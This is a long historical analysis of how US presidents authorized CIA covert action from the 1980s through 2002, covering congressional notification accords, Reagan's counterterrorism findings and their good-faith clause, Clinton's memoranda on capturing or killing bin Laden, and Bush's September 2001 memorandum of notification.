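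The committee could still fail to learn of a step that nobody had sent to higher officials. In October 1984 the press revealed that the CIA had produced a manual advising the contras on, among other things, using violence for political ends. Some passages could be read as calling for assassination, which Reagan's executive order prohibited. The committee had not known about the manual. A training manual needs little money and may never reach the White House, so the CIA would have reported this one only if someone there had foreseen the scandal.

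By then the Senate committee's majority thought the program had come to focus too much on changing Nicaragua's government. The second Boland Amendment, which became law on October 12, 1984, barred any agency involved in intelligence from spending available funds on the contras' military operations. The NSC staff had been raising money from foreign governments since the CIA's funds ran out in May. It now took over the whole operation and concealed it from Congress.

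### From an agreement to a statute

Casey and the committee added to the accords on June 17, 1986. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report of Activities* (1989), the CIA director now had to report the first decision to supply significant military equipment in a paramilitary program, as well as significant changes in the quantity or quality of that equipment or in the level of participation by US officials, contractors or agents. The committee also had to be told if a program involved an agency the president had not chosen to run it, or unusual foreign participation.

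When the senators signed, Casey had been hiding a finding on arms sales to Iran from them for five months, and he hid it for another five. At his request, the addendum preserved exceptions for exceptional circumstances. The accords improved the rules for reporting later steps, but they depended on Casey's good faith.

The 1991 statute turned the central idea of the accords into law. It requires reporting of both significant changes to a covert action and significant undertakings under an existing finding. This closely follows the accords' distinction between steps that alter a program's scope and steps that are significant in themselves. The statute also applies more broadly than the accords, which were only between the CIA director and one Senate committee.

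But Congress left the accords' more concrete tests out of the statutory text. The six factors it added in 2010 do not include the involvement of US personnel or approval by a higher authority. They also omit a first shipment of weapons to a rebel group, which the 1986 addendum specifically covered.

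## The counterterrorism findings of 1984 to 1986 and Clinton's amendments

While Congress was learning about the harbor mining, the White House was asking Casey for another finding, this one on terrorism. On April 3, 1984, six days before Goldwater's letter, Reagan approved National Security Decision Directive 138 (NSDD-138). Bombings in Beirut killed more than 260 Americans in 1983 and 1984, and kidnappers there seized William Buckley, the CIA's station chief, in March 1984.

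The directive's text is in the Reagan Library's *Iran/Arms Transaction*, a folder from the White House counsel's files. The directive required the CIA director to work with friendly security services on the "pre-emptive neutralization" of anti-American terrorist groups. It also required him to provide a draft of a new finding that included "lawful measures" to neutralize or counter terrorist organizations and their leaders, whether the United States acted alone or with others. The president's senior national security advisers were to review the draft by the end of May.

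NSDD-138 does not define "neutralize", which could mean anything from arrest to killing, but it requires the CIA's plan to comply with Executive Order 12333, which bans assassination. The directive specified what departments should prepare, and the CIA still needed a finding before it could act. Inkstick, an online magazine, therefore overstated the directive's effect on covert action when it described it in April 2026 as a legal framework for preemptive attacks on other countries.

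### The finding of November 1984

Reagan signed the finding on November 13, 1984, a week after his reelection, according to *1984 Order Gave CIA Latitude* (Woodward and Pincus, 1988), a Washington Post report based on unnamed sources. The Los Angeles Times' *Beirut Blast Raises New Issues, Despite CIA Denial* (May 1985) dates the signing to the end of November.

The counsel's folder also holds pages from *Veil*, Bob Woodward's book about Casey's CIA, which describe the plan. The agency would train small units of foreigners to strike terrorists who were about to attack an American embassy or base. It would start with three five-man units in Lebanon, for about $1 million.

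John McMahon, who had sent the Ethiopia memorandum up for approval in 1980 and was now Casey's deputy, fought the idea. He argued that the CIA would be taking part in assassinations if it controlled the units, and would in effect be launching unguided missiles if it did not. He also doubted that the agency would ever have intelligence good enough to justify striking first.

Stanley Sporkin, the CIA's general counsel, answered the first objection in a legal opinion. He called a preemptive strike "preemptive self-defense" and compared it to a policeman shooting first at a man who is pointing a gun at him. The comparison holds only if the intelligence identifies the threat as clearly as the policeman sees the gun, so it does not resolve McMahon's doubt about the intelligence.

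Other career officers feared that the squads would disobey orders or create martyrs, and that the CIA would get the blame. According to the Los Angeles Times, two earlier presidential orders might already have covered the work, including one under which the United States was training counterterrorism personnel from dozens of countries. But the officers might have to answer for the operation and wanted the president's signature on it, so they may have insisted, with Casey's agreement, on a new order. In the Pastora case, Casey had been willing to rely on an old finding over his deputy's objection.

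### The good-faith clause

Under the most disputed sentence of the finding, as Woodward and Pincus report it, actions taken in good faith and as part of an approved operation "must be and are deemed" lawful.

"Must be" requires officers to obey the law, while "are deemed" treats them in advance as having done so. One of the reporters' sources said the drafters wanted to get around the assassination ban. Others said officials had added "must be" to satisfy lawyers who thought the finding conflicted with the ban. Another source thought the result was loose enough for any lawyer "to drive a truck through".

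The clause could plausibly have had some legal effect, because the assassination ban was part of an executive order and a president can make exceptions to his own orders. He cannot excuse a violation of a statute in the same way. The clause would also have shifted attention from what an officer did to what the officer believed, so an officer who honestly thought a killing fell within an approved operation would have had less reason to ask first.

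Woodward and Pincus compare the 1984 clause, which offered protection for future actions, to Reagan's December 1985 finding on the Iran arms sales, which ratified "all prior actions" by US officials. Congress outlawed retroactive approval in 1991. The 1991 statute does not mention clauses that offer protection in advance, although its ban on authorizing illegal acts would limit their effect.

Hardly anyone in Congress knew enough to object. Reagan told Casey to notify only the Gang of Eight. According to *Veil*, Casey liked this arrangement because it kept out talkative staff. The intelligence committees did not hear about the good-faith language. All four of the top committee posts changed hands in January 1985, and the Los Angeles Times found that nobody had briefed the new leaders on the finding. The Washington Post's *Sen. Leahy Probes CIA Operations* (1985) reports only that there was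 some question whether the Senate committee's new chairman and vice chairman had received all the details.

A finding can therefore stay in force after the members who were told about it have left their posts. The present 180-day rule on limited notice would not have helped much, because the deadline, counted from November 13, 1984, would have fallen on May 12, 1985, after the program had ended in disaster.

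### The Beirut car bomb

On March 8, 1985, a car bomb exploded near the Beirut home of Mohammed Hussein Fadlallah, a Shia cleric whom the CIA linked to the attacks on Americans. It killed more than 80 people and injured about 200, but Fadlallah was unhurt. Woodward and Pincus attribute the bombing to Lebanese intelligence officers whom US officials had first considered as possible partners under the November finding.

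The CIA denied responsibility, and the committees seem to have accepted this, at least at first. According to the Los Angeles Times, the agency had set aside $100,000 and arranged for US Army Special Forces to do the training, but had not put the plan into effect. CIA officers had come to distrust the Lebanese officer who was supposed to pick the recruits, thinking he either could not control the men or meant to use them for his own purposes. The House intelligence committee said in June 1985 that it had no evidence of CIA involvement or advance knowledge, according to the encyclopedia article *1985 Beirut car bombings*.

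In *Veil*, Woodward instead writes that Casey, frustrated by his own agency's caution, turned to Saudi Arabia, which promised $3 million. Woodward and Pincus repeat that Casey asked the Saudis to fund and organize the bombing outside official channels. A more recent book chapter, *Let's Find a Way to Go after Them*, also concludes that the CIA was actively involved in a plot against Fadlallah.

Woodward relied heavily on unnamed sources and on what he said Casey had admitted on his deathbed, so the question remains open. If he is right, tighter wording in the finding would not have prevented the bombing, because Casey avoided the finding altogether, believing that the people working under it were too slow and too careful.

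Reagan rescinded the finding on April 10, and the process may have started before the bombing. *Antiterrorist Plan Rescinded After Unauthorized Bombing* (Woodward and Babcock, 1985) made this public on May 12. NZPA-Reuter reported that Senator Leahy, now the Senate committee's vice chairman, confirmed the program had existed and said he was investigating it along with about half a dozen other CIA operations. Both committees demanded an explanation and finally received the finding's text. When members asked about the good-faith clause, the CIA assured them that the order no longer applied.

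### The clause returns, then disappears

The assurance lasted about three months. Hijackers seized TWA Flight 847 in June 1985, and on August 11 Reagan signed a second counterterrorism finding that contained a similar good-faith clause.

According to the archive's list of withheld papers, this finding is one page long and has a separate two-page paper on the "scope of activities". The government has not released either. It has released an undated White House memorandum to Casey, which is in the Reagan Library's *Counterterrorism* folder and has the same control number as the August papers. In the memorandum, the White House tells Casey that the president has signed the finding and asks for briefings once Casey has "established the new programs and expanded the existing programs" that the finding anticipated.

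So Reagan had approved at least some programs that did not yet exist. The briefings were to go to Oliver North and Vincent Cannistraro of the NSC staff, so that the national security adviser could keep the president informed. They had written the August 9 memorandum to McFarlane about the finding, so, as in Nicaragua, the White House would hear about new steps through people who had helped launch the policy. The memorandum calls only for progress reports on programs already set up, not for review beforehand.

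In January 1986 another directive, NSDD-207, created a subgroup to review counterterrorism operations outside a crisis. A member of the NSC staff would chair it, and its parent committee included the State, Defense and Justice Departments. The subgroup gave other departments a place to raise objections, but the directive did not require it to approve each operation in advance.

The committees learned of the August finding fairly quickly and kept questioning the clause. On May 12, 1986, Reagan signed a replacement without it. Woodward and Pincus do not explain why he dropped it, but the committees had objected to it twice, which probably mattered.

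The change gives some support to the view that notifying Congress can restrain a president even when he doesn't need its approval. But it took eighteen months and a newspaper report to remove the clause permanently, and the committees could not press the issue until they had seen the wording.

### Was it a license to kill?

The Post published the clause on October 5, 1988, a month before the presidential election, and the White House disputed the story. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Denies He Gave CIA a 'License to Kill'* quotes the president as saying that his 1981 directive against assassination was still in force. Vice President Bush, then running to succeed him, said the report was "absolutely not" true. White House spokesman Marlin Fitzwater confirmed that Reagan had signed counterterrorism authorizations in those years but said they did not allow the killing of suspects and were not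 meant to.

Reagan pointed to the assassination ban, but that does not rebut the claim that the findings protected officers who might otherwise have broken it. Nobody had claimed that he repealed the ban. Fitzwater's denial is more direct, but he offered no text to support it.

*Veil* contains better evidence against calling the finding a license to kill. In its account of the November 1984 meeting, Casey told Reagan that the finding would only authorize training the units and putting them in place, and that they would need another finding before acting in a specific case. If so, the good-faith clause, which applied to approved operations, would have protected officers only after the president had separately approved a strike.

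The text probably did not bind Casey to this. Woodward reports that Casey explained it aloud, at a meeting where Poindexter later claimed that "Casey mumbled, and Ronald Reagan nodded off". Other reporting from 1985 describes broader authority. The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Terrorist Unit Blamed in Beirut Bombing* cites several sources who said the plan included authority to kill suspected terrorists if there was no alternative. The newspaper's later account describes the teams as available whenever the United States learned of an imminent attack. Neither mentions a second finding.

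The 1984 finding most likely left open the possibility of killing in some circumstances, with Casey promising a further decision before it happened. It is unknown whether he would have kept that spoken promise, but it was a weak safeguard given how he treated the Senate committee over Nicaragua. Woodward and Pincus could find nobody who had died as a result of either finding.

### The 1986 finding in 1998

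The 1986 finding was still in force in October 1988, and it was probably the one the Clinton administration was using ten years later. *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, a chapter in the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, refers to a 1986 finding that authorized covert action against terrorism worldwide.

By early 1998 the CIA had a plan to capture Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, in Afghanistan. Afghan tribal fighters would raid Tarnak Farms, his walled compound near Kandahar, at night and hide him for up to a month before handing him over to the Americans for trial. The agency rehearsed its part repeatedly. The 9/11 Commission thought the old finding "probably provided adequate authority" for the raid.

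CIA managers drafted a Memorandum of Notification (MON) anyway. The commission suggests that they wanted written proof that the agency was not acting on its own, as their predecessors may have in 1984. James Pavitt, the second-ranking official in the operations directorate, worried that people might die and that the plan somewhat resembled an assassination. He also did not want to take several million dollars from his own budget or ask the congressional committees for the money. The leadership cleared the draft despite his misgivings and sent it to the NSC.

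The raid never happened. CIA director George Tenet recalled canceling it himself in late May because his senior operations officers advised against it, although others remembered the decision differently. The field officer who knew the tribal fighters best had put the chance of capturing or killing bin Laden at about 40 percent, and the agency's counterterrorism center told the attorney general it was 30 percent.

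Drafting the MON at least forced senior officials to discuss deaths, cost and the appearance of assassination before anyone acted. If they had relied on the 1986 finding alone, some of that discussion might have stayed inside the CIA.

### From one memorandum to the next

After al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania on August 7, 1998, Clinton began to sign a series of MONs on bin Laden. He signed each one in response to a chance to use a particular local force, according to the 9/11 Commission staff statement *Intelligence Policy*.

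| Date of MON | Who could act for the CIA | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| August 1998 | Afghan tribal fighters | Capture bin Laden and his associates, with lethal force only in self-defense |
| December 24, 1998 | The same fighters | Kill bin Laden or his lieutenants if capture was not feasible |
| February 1999 | The Northern Alliance, the main Afghan force fighting the Taliban | Capture him, with unclear authority to kill |
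| July 1999 | Several foreign governments | Capture him and his principal lieutenants |
| December 1999 | Foreign proxies generally | Detain his lieutenants without handing them to the United States, with lethal force if necessary |

The August memorandum also let the CIA attack bin Laden in other ways, which the commission does not describe. In July 1999 Clinton reportedly authorized another operation, under carefully limited circumstances, that would have killed bin Laden if it had succeeded.

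After al-Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS *Cole* in October 2000, the administration added several people to the July 1999 memorandum, according to the 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat*. The 1986 finding applied to terrorism anywhere, but officials added people to these capture authorities one decision at a time.

### The Christmas Eve memorandum

The memorandum of December 1998 went furthest. On December 20, Clinton's senior advisers had decided against firing cruise missiles at a house in Kandahar where bin Laden was thought to be staying, partly because the strike might have killed hundreds of bystanders. They then turned to the tribal fighters. A raid would almost certainly become a gunfight, and the August memorandum was not well suited to one.

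Early drafts still authorized only bin Laden's capture, and the fighters would not be paid if they killed him. On December 21 the CIA's leaders asked that the fighters be paid in either case. Tenet and Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, then drafted permission to kill bin Laden if the CIA and the fighters judged that they could not capture him. According to the commission, the CIA and the fighters already seemed to have reached that judgment. Clinton approved the document on December 24.

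The administration argued, much as Sporkin had in 1984, that killing someone who posed an imminent threat to the United States was self-defense under the law of armed conflict and therefore not assassination. Two government lawyers told the 9/11 Commission that they had concluded the memorandum did not violate the ban on assassination.

But the safeguards were much stronger than in 1984. Clinton's memorandum concerned a known enemy and a specific group of fighters, and a Justice Department lawyer worked on the draft. Attorney General Janet Reno warned the president in writing that al-Qaeda might retaliate against US officials, although she raised no legal objection. The administration briefed congressional leaders. Under Tenet's instructions, the fighters were to avoid killing others unnecessarily and not to harm bin Laden or his lieutenants if they surrendered, and they would not be paid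 if they broke these rules.

The CIA officer in the field first told the fighters, in his own words, that everyone in America, from the president down, wanted bin Laden "stopped". He then read them the instructions word for word. The fighters replied that they would try to take bin Laden alive and did not intend to kill him.

### Two readings of the authority to kill

Clinton and Berger later told the 9/11 Commission that the president's intent had been clear, and that he wanted bin Laden dead. Tenet and the CIA's managers, officers and lawyers said that, except in one specific case, the agency was allowed to kill him only while trying to capture him. A former head of the agency's bin Laden unit recalled that they "always talked about how much easier it would have been to kill him".

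The documents give some support to both sides. The White House could cite the December memorandum. But in February 1999, when Tenet asked for authority to enlist the Northern Alliance, the draft repeated the December language, and Clinton replaced the key part with more ambiguous wording. He told the commission that he could not remember why, and none of its other witnesses could explain it. Tenet saw no significance in the edit and took the new text to mean the same as the August 1998 memorandum.

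Later in 1999, the lawyers returned to the August 1998 language for new partners. When an NSC official sent the CIA a draft that December, she cited only the August 1998 and July 1999 memoranda as precedents. A CIA lawyer working from those papers would have had good reason to think the agency's job was to capture bin Laden.

Secrecy made the confusion worse. The NSC's legal adviser told four senior officials, including Reno and the secretaries of state and defense, about the Christmas Eve memorandum, but none of them could keep a copy. The commission found the two groups' disagreement understandable, given how few people saw the memorandum and what the later documents contained.

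Both groups were speaking after September 11, when former White House officials had reason to stress how much they had authorized and CIA officials had reason to stress the limits on that authority. But the CIA's reading fits most of the memoranda. Whatever Clinton intended, he approved clear wording for a standing order to kill bin Laden only once, and he removed it two months later.

### What narrow drafting cost

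The United States' demand that bin Laden be captured, not killed, most clearly caused problems with Ahmed Shah Massoud, the commander of the Northern Alliance. When CIA officers told him about it, one of them saw him wince. Another, Gary Schroen, remembered him answering, "You guys are crazy". Schroen thought the demand inhibited Massoud's forces but did not stop them completely.

It is less clear that broader wording would have led to bin Laden's death. He was usually based near Kandahar, far from Massoud's front lines. The tribal fighters had permission to kill him from December 1998 but staged no attack during 1999. Richard Clarke, the NSC's counterterrorism coordinator, wrote to Berger in January 1999 that the CIA's sources had shown "no inclination" to use their expanded authority. By the end of 1999 the agency gave none of its plans in Afghanistan more than a 15 percent chance of capturing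 him, mainly because it doubted that its partners could or would do it.

The government had also considered killing bin Laden with cruise missiles, an option that did not depend on the CIA's instructions to its proxies. It did not launch them in December 1998 or in 1999 because officials doubted the intelligence or feared killing other people, problems that would have remained under any MON.

The need for a new document did not necessarily cause much delay. The Christmas Eve memorandum went from a capture-only draft to a signed permission to kill in less than a week. Uncertainty was the greater problem, because officers had to work out what they were allowed to do from several documents with different wording, at least one of which most of them had not seen. Clearer drafting and wider circulation inside the CIA could have fixed this without giving the agency broader authority.

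The limits may also have saved lives. In August 2000 the tribal fighters reported that they had tried to ambush bin Laden's convoy but called it off when they realized women and children were in one of the vehicles. The CIA could not confirm the story, and its officers had doubted earlier reports of ambushes. If the story was true, the fighters did what the agency's rules required. Each new memorandum also gave people outside the CIA a chance to object, and at least once the president changed the text himself.

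In March 2001 Condoleezza Rice, President George W. Bush's national security adviser, asked Tenet for a single document consolidating the authorities for Afghanistan and adding broader ones. Tenet delivered drafts that month but observed that the government would normally set a policy before granting the authority to carry it out. Rice's deputy, Stephen Hadley, agreed, and they put the drafts aside until the new administration had settled its policy on al-Qaeda, Afghanistan and Pakistan. That review was still unfinished in the summer. Six days after the September 11 attacks, Bush signed a far broader memorandum to replace Clinton's.

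## The Memorandum of Notification of September 17, 2001

The CIA had wanted broader powers against al-Qaeda well before the attacks, as the drafts Tenet delivered in March 2001 show. Woodward writes in *About Tenet's Memoir* that Cofer Black, Tenet's counterterrorism chief, told Rice on July 10 that the president should give the agency new covert action authorities. After September 11, nobody proposed waiting for a policy review.

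### Six days of drafting

John Rizzo, the CIA's deputy general counsel, stayed in his office on the morning of the attacks while most of the building evacuated. He recalls in his memoir, *Company Man* (2014), that he began listing possible covert actions from memory on a yellow legal pad. Clinton's memoranda seemed to him "honeycombed with conditions and caveats," and he thought even Tenet's draft from the spring, which clearly allowed the CIA to kill bin Laden, no longer went far enough.

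He drafted a provision for lethal action against members of al-Qaeda "and any affiliated groups", or words to that effect. He meant anyone in al-Qaeda, or acting under its direction or influence, who had taken part in the attacks or was planning more. He then realized that suspects could not reveal their plans if they were killed, so he added "capture, detain and question." He did not know where the CIA would hold prisoners, and he did not think about how it would question them. He also noted that the CIA should be able to call on other federal agencies and foreign governments.

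Over the next few days John Bellinger, the NSC's legal adviser, held long sessions on the text with senior lawyers from the White House and the national security agencies. Rizzo said in a FRONTLINE interview, Moughty's *John Rizzo* (2011), that the original language came from the CIA and that the draft went through the NSC, the cabinet secretaries and Vice President Cheney's office before reaching Bush. He could not remember anyone expressing reservations about its scope.

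So people outside the CIA did review the memorandum itself, though quickly. Rizzo says they all agreed, but his account should be read with some caution. His part in the CIA's interrogation program later kept him from becoming general counsel, which gave him a reason to stress how widely others had agreed.

### Tenet's request

Tenet took a draft to Camp David on September 15, where Bush and his advisers spent the day discussing how to respond. Woodward and Balz (2002), in *At Camp David, Advise and Dissent*, drew on participants' recollections and some notes of the meeting. They report that Tenet asked for a broad order that would let the CIA run covert operations without formal approval for each one, and that he wanted the president to encourage the agency to take risks.

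Under Clinton, the CIA had needed a new memorandum for almost every new group of proxies. Tenet asked Bush to end that arrangement because it involved too much "lawyering, reviews and debate," according to Woodward's later book *Bush at War*, quoted in *"The Gloves Come Off" Memorandum of Notification* on the national security blog emptywheel.

Bush could grant only part of this, because a president can waive his own approval of each operation but not the statutory duty to tell Congress about significant ones. On paper, a major operation under the new memorandum could still require written notice to Congress even if nobody at the White House had to approve it.

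Woodward and Balz report that the draft was written as an amendment to the counterterrorism finding Reagan had signed on May 12, 1986, and that it superseded five of Clinton's memoranda, presumably those of August 1998 to December 1999. Amending the old finding rather than issuing a new one made little legal difference, because the duty to notify Congress was the same. Replacing Clinton's memoranda mattered more, because it freed CIA officers from the conflicting wording of those documents but also from the conditions in them.

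### The clause the government released

The government has released only a small part of the memorandum's text. The most important passage appears in *Overall History and Operation of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program*, a chapter of the Senate intelligence committee's study of that program. The memorandum authorized the CIA director to "undertake operations designed to capture and detain" people who posed a "continuing, serious threat of violence or death" to Americans or US interests, or who were "planning terrorist activities."

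Earlier authorities had let the CIA detain specific, named individuals while they awaited formal criminal charges. The new clause named nobody. According to the Senate study, it left the agency significant discretion over three decisions that a court or a prosecutor would normally have a say in:

- whom to detain
- what facts were enough to justify it
- how long to hold the person

The wording is broad even for a counterterrorism measure. Rizzo describes the passage as authorizing the capture of al-Qaeda terrorists, but the released text does not mention al-Qaeda or the September 11 attacks. The second category does not require a threat to Americans. Other paragraphs may narrow the passage, but a CIA officer reading it in isolation could have applied it to a member of almost any terrorist group.

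A CIA briefing paper for White House and NSC officials, *Approved Interogation Program*, paraphrases the power as covering "Global terrorists and their supporters." The released clause does not mention supporters. The paraphrase still limits the power to people who pose a serious threat or are planning attacks, so the practical difference may be small, but officials who had only the briefing paper would have had a slightly different idea of what Bush had approved.

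The Senate study also found that the memorandum made no reference to interrogation. *Eighth Declaration of Marilyn A. Dorn* (2007), a sworn statement by a CIA official, supports this finding by reporting that the agency searched for a document signed by Bush that outlined interrogation methods and did not find one. The New York Times reported in 2006, citing three former intelligence officials, that the memorandum authorized the CIA to detain and interrogate suspects. Those officials may have been describing how the agency understood its authority. Rizzo told FRONTLINE that Bush directed the CIA to capture senior al-Qaeda figures and obtain information from them, and that the CIA proposed the interrogation program and its techniques.

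The CIA began preparing to use the detention power before the president granted it. On September 14, a CIA operations chief emailed stations abroad to ask where the agency might put detention facilities. This was probably proper, since the law allows planning before a president signs, but it suggests how confident the CIA was of getting what it had asked for. Senior counterterrorism officers met on September 26 to discuss the new authority.

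### The paragraphs still withheld

The government has not released the memorandum's language on killing, but such language almost certainly exists. Rizzo, who helped write the memorandum, recalls one short paragraph authorizing lethal action against al-Qaeda terrorists in "simple and stark" language. Woodward and Balz report that Tenet's draft included the use of deadly force. In a passage of his memoir quoted by 911plus, an online archive, Tenet writes only that Bush approved the CIA's recommendations on September 17 and gave the agency "broad authorities to engage al-Qa'ida".

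The limits on that power are much less certain. The phrase about affiliated groups comes from Rizzo's notes on the first day, and he does not claim that it survived into the final text. If it did, the CIA could have added new targets without an amendment as groups joined or imitated al-Qaeda. It is also not public whether targets had to pose an imminent threat or who had to approve them.

Jane Mayer's *The Dark Side*, which emptywheel also quotes, says that Bush delegated to Tenet the authority to decide, case by case, whom to kill, kidnap, or detain and interrogate. *Bush at War* similarly describes Tenet and his senior deputies as approving captures abroad. The released clause is consistent with this on detention. Tenet's approval would have been some check on the officers running an operation, since he ranked above them, but it would not have involved anyone outside the CIA.

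Journalists have attributed many other powers to the memorandum, with varying support. At Camp David, Tenet presented a "Worldwide Attack Matrix" of operations in 80 countries, some under way and some only proposed. They ranged from routine propaganda to lethal action, and in some countries CIA teams would break into buildings for information. Tenet also proposed:

- using armed Predator drones against bin Laden and his lieutenants
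- paying foreign intelligence services, some of which used torture, to act as surrogates
- sending paramilitary teams to work with the Northern Alliance
- tracking al-Qaeda's money through secret computer surveillance

The matrix was separate from the draft memorandum, so it is evidence of what the CIA planned to do, but not necessarily of what Bush's text authorized. *Bush at War* reports that Bush approved every one of Tenet's requests to expand the CIA's role and rejected most of Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's efforts to scale them back. Woodward and Balz describe Rumsfeld as enthusiastic, which seems at odds with this. Perhaps he liked the plan but wanted the Pentagon to control more of it.

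Mayer's most serious claim is that the memorandum let CIA officers enter private property and monitor suspects' communications and finances inside the United States when necessary. None of the released text supports this. It could still be true, because the CIA's briefing paper confirms that the memorandum granted "additional covert action authorities" beyond detention but doesn't list them.

### What Congress heard

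Rizzo writes that the intelligence committees received the memorandum a day after Bush signed it, which would be September 18, and that Republicans and Democrats both asked whether it was enough. He thought nothing was left to add, because the drafters had "filled the entire covert-action tool kit".

He doesn't specify whether every committee member saw the text or only the leaders. According to emptywheel, Cheney kept notice of activities under the memorandum to the "Gang of Four," the senior member of each party on the two committees, but that claim seems to concern later developments at least as much as the original document. Dorn's declaration gives a hint about the first days. It explains that NSC officials restricted access to the memorandum because of "extraordinary circumstances" affecting vital US interests. The statutory test for Gang of Eight notice uses almost the same wording.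 But Dorn was explaining restrictions on access in general, so the resemblance does not prove that Bush limited notice to Congress.

Notice to the congressional committees had served as a safeguard under Reagan, when their repeated questions helped remove the good-faith clause from his counterterrorism findings. In September 2001, if Rizzo is right, the members who were briefed responded to the same kind of notice with pressure to do more. They also had no list of the operations to come, so they could hardly have objected to particular ones.

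The money followed at once. In a letter dated September 20, published as the CIA's *Reprogramming-Blanket Authority for FY 01 Funds* (2001), the agency's executive director, A. B. Krongard, told Congress that managers were reviewing all of the year's remaining funds to see what they could move into counterterrorism. This included money for covert action. The letter went to six people:

| Recipient | Position |
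|---|---|
| Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi | Chairman and ranking Democrat, House intelligence committee |
| Bob Graham and Richard Shelby | Chairman and vice chairman, Senate intelligence committee |
| Jerry Lewis and Daniel Inouye | Chairmen, House and Senate appropriations subcommittees on defense |

Krongard promised details immediately after the fiscal year ended, which was ten days away. In the meantime, the CIA could shift money between programs and explain later. The delay was short, and the request for flexibility was understandable nine days after the attacks. But the letter does not mention the memorandum, so Lewis and Inouye learned from it that covert action money might move, but not what the president had authorized the CIA to spend it on.

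Tenet was seeking hundreds of millions of dollars in new funding, and Rizzo remembered "a flood of money" that overwhelmed the agency's systems. The congressional committees' usual leverage, the threat to withhold funds, was weak because a committee can make that threat only if it is willing to be seen withholding them.

### The public authorization for war

The memorandum is separate from the Authorization for Use of Military Force, which both chambers of Congress passed on September 14 and Bush signed on September 18, the day after he signed the memorandum. The two are easy to confuse because both concern force against al-Qaeda and neither has an end date.

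The authorization is a public statute, while the memorandum is a secret decision by the president. The authorization allows the president to use necessary and appropriate force against the nations, organizations or people he determines were responsible for the September 11 attacks or harbored those responsible. The memorandum's released detention clause does not require such a link to the attacks. The memorandum also covers work that involves no force, such as cooperation with foreign services.

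The authorization and the memorandum serve different legal purposes. *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, a later White House policy on strikes and captures away from active battlefields, lists the authorization among the president's principal domestic authorities to use force. The memorandum of notification met the separate legal requirement for covert action. The CIA could rely on both for a drone strike.

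Bush signed the memorandum before the authorization became law, so it cannot have depended on the authorization at the time. If Congress repealed the authorization, the memorandum would not lapse automatically, but the CIA's lawyers might need another legal basis for some lethal operations.

### A title too secret to print

In 2003, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and four other groups requested records on the treatment of prisoners, and they then sued for them. The items they later specified included any directive by Bush allowing the CIA to set up detention facilities abroad. The CIA refused to confirm or deny that such a document existed, and in 2005 a federal district court accepted the refusal.

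On September 6, 2006, while the case was on appeal, Bush publicly acknowledged that the CIA had held and questioned terrorism suspects in secret. The agency dropped its refusal that November and admitted having a relevant document. The following year, Dorn described it as a 12-page memorandum from Bush to the members of the NSC, with a two-page cover note to the CIA director. It also dealt with matters unrelated to the groups' requests. The CIA withheld all 14 pages, and even the name of the special program restricting access to them was secret.

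The dispute then moved to two Justice Department memoranda on interrogation from May 2005, which the government released in 2009 with redactions. Judge Alvin Hellerstein, who had read the full versions, thought some of the redacted passages identified only the source of the CIA's authority, but the government insisted that they concerned an intelligence method. Hellerstein offered to let the government substitute a neutral phrase, and its lawyer declined, according to court transcripts quoted in emptywheel's *The CIA Continues to Cover Up Bush's Authorization of Torture*. At one closed hearing, according to the ACLU's *Document a Day*, a government lawyer claimed that even the font of Bush's directive was classified.

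In *ACLU v. Dep't of Justice* (2012), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit sided with the government, ruling that the passages could stay secret because releasing them would reveal the existence and scope of an "active intelligence activity." The judges relied on classified statements from officials including James Jones, President Obama's national security adviser.

At least some of the words the government blacked out were the end of a title. The Justice Department had cited Tenet's rules for interrogators, whose full title is *Guidelines on Interrogations Conducted Pursuant to the Presidential Memorandum of Notification of 17 September 2001* (2003). The full title came out after the Senate study, in a lawsuit by the journalist Jason Leopold, according to emptywheel.

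By then there was little reason to keep the secret. Woodward and Balz had described the memorandum in January 2002, and the ACLU (2015) quotes CIA guidance declassifying the fact that it authorized the detention program. The government may have feared that confirming the document would draw attention to its other uses, but that is a better argument for withholding the other paragraphs than for withholding a title and a date. Most of the 12 pages remain classified, and the copy of Tenet's guidelines that the CIA released in 2020 still has part of the passage on their legal authority blacked out.

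### How long it has lasted

On January 22, 2009, Obama ordered an end to the CIA's detention program. The memorandum evidently remained in effect after that order, because the appeals court was still protecting an "active" activity more than three years later, when the CIA no longer had a detention program. Rizzo had also told FRONTLINE that Obama's incoming team signaled it would keep many of the agency's programs.

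In 2014 Rizzo wrote that, as far as he knew, the memorandum "remains in effect to this day". He had retired from the CIA by then, so he may not have known about changes made after he left. Any president since Bush could have amended or canceled it by signing another classified memorandum.

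## Targeted killing under the 2001 memorandum

The memorandum's paragraph on killing is still secret, so the best evidence of its scope is how the CIA used it. The agency first used its lethal authority in Afghanistan, where the United States was openly at war. *Testimony of William C. Banks* (Banks, 2012) describes two early cases. In November 2001 a Predator drone killed Mohammed Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief, near Kabul. In May 2002 the CIA tried and failed to kill Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, an Afghan faction leader who had vowed to topple the new government and attack US forces. Hekmatyar was a poor fit for an authority aimed at al-Qaeda, but the government could have defended the attempt as part of the war, and Banks does not link it to the memorandum.

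### Yemen, November 2002

On November 3, 2002, a CIA Predator fired a missile at a car in Yemen and killed all six people inside. The target was Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harethi, a senior al-Qaeda figure suspected of helping to plan the bombing of the USS *Cole*. It was the first time the United States had used an armed Predator outside Afghanistan.

The link between the strike and the 2001 memorandum is fairly firm, although it rests on unnamed officials. *CIA's License To Kill* (CBS News, December 2002) attributes the strike to a secret finding, signed after September 11, that directed the CIA to attack al-Qaeda covertly anywhere in the world. *Bush Has Widened Authority of C.I.A. to Kill Terrorists* (Risen and Johnston, The New York Times, 2002) gives much the same account.

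They also describe a list of about two dozen terrorist leaders whom the CIA could kill if capture was impractical and it could keep civilian casualties low. The CIA updated the list in consultation with other counterterrorism agencies, and the evidence against each person had to be "clear and convincing." The president did not have to approve the names. Officials said the finding covered al-Qaeda operatives in general and the list only set priorities, so the list did little to limit the CIA.

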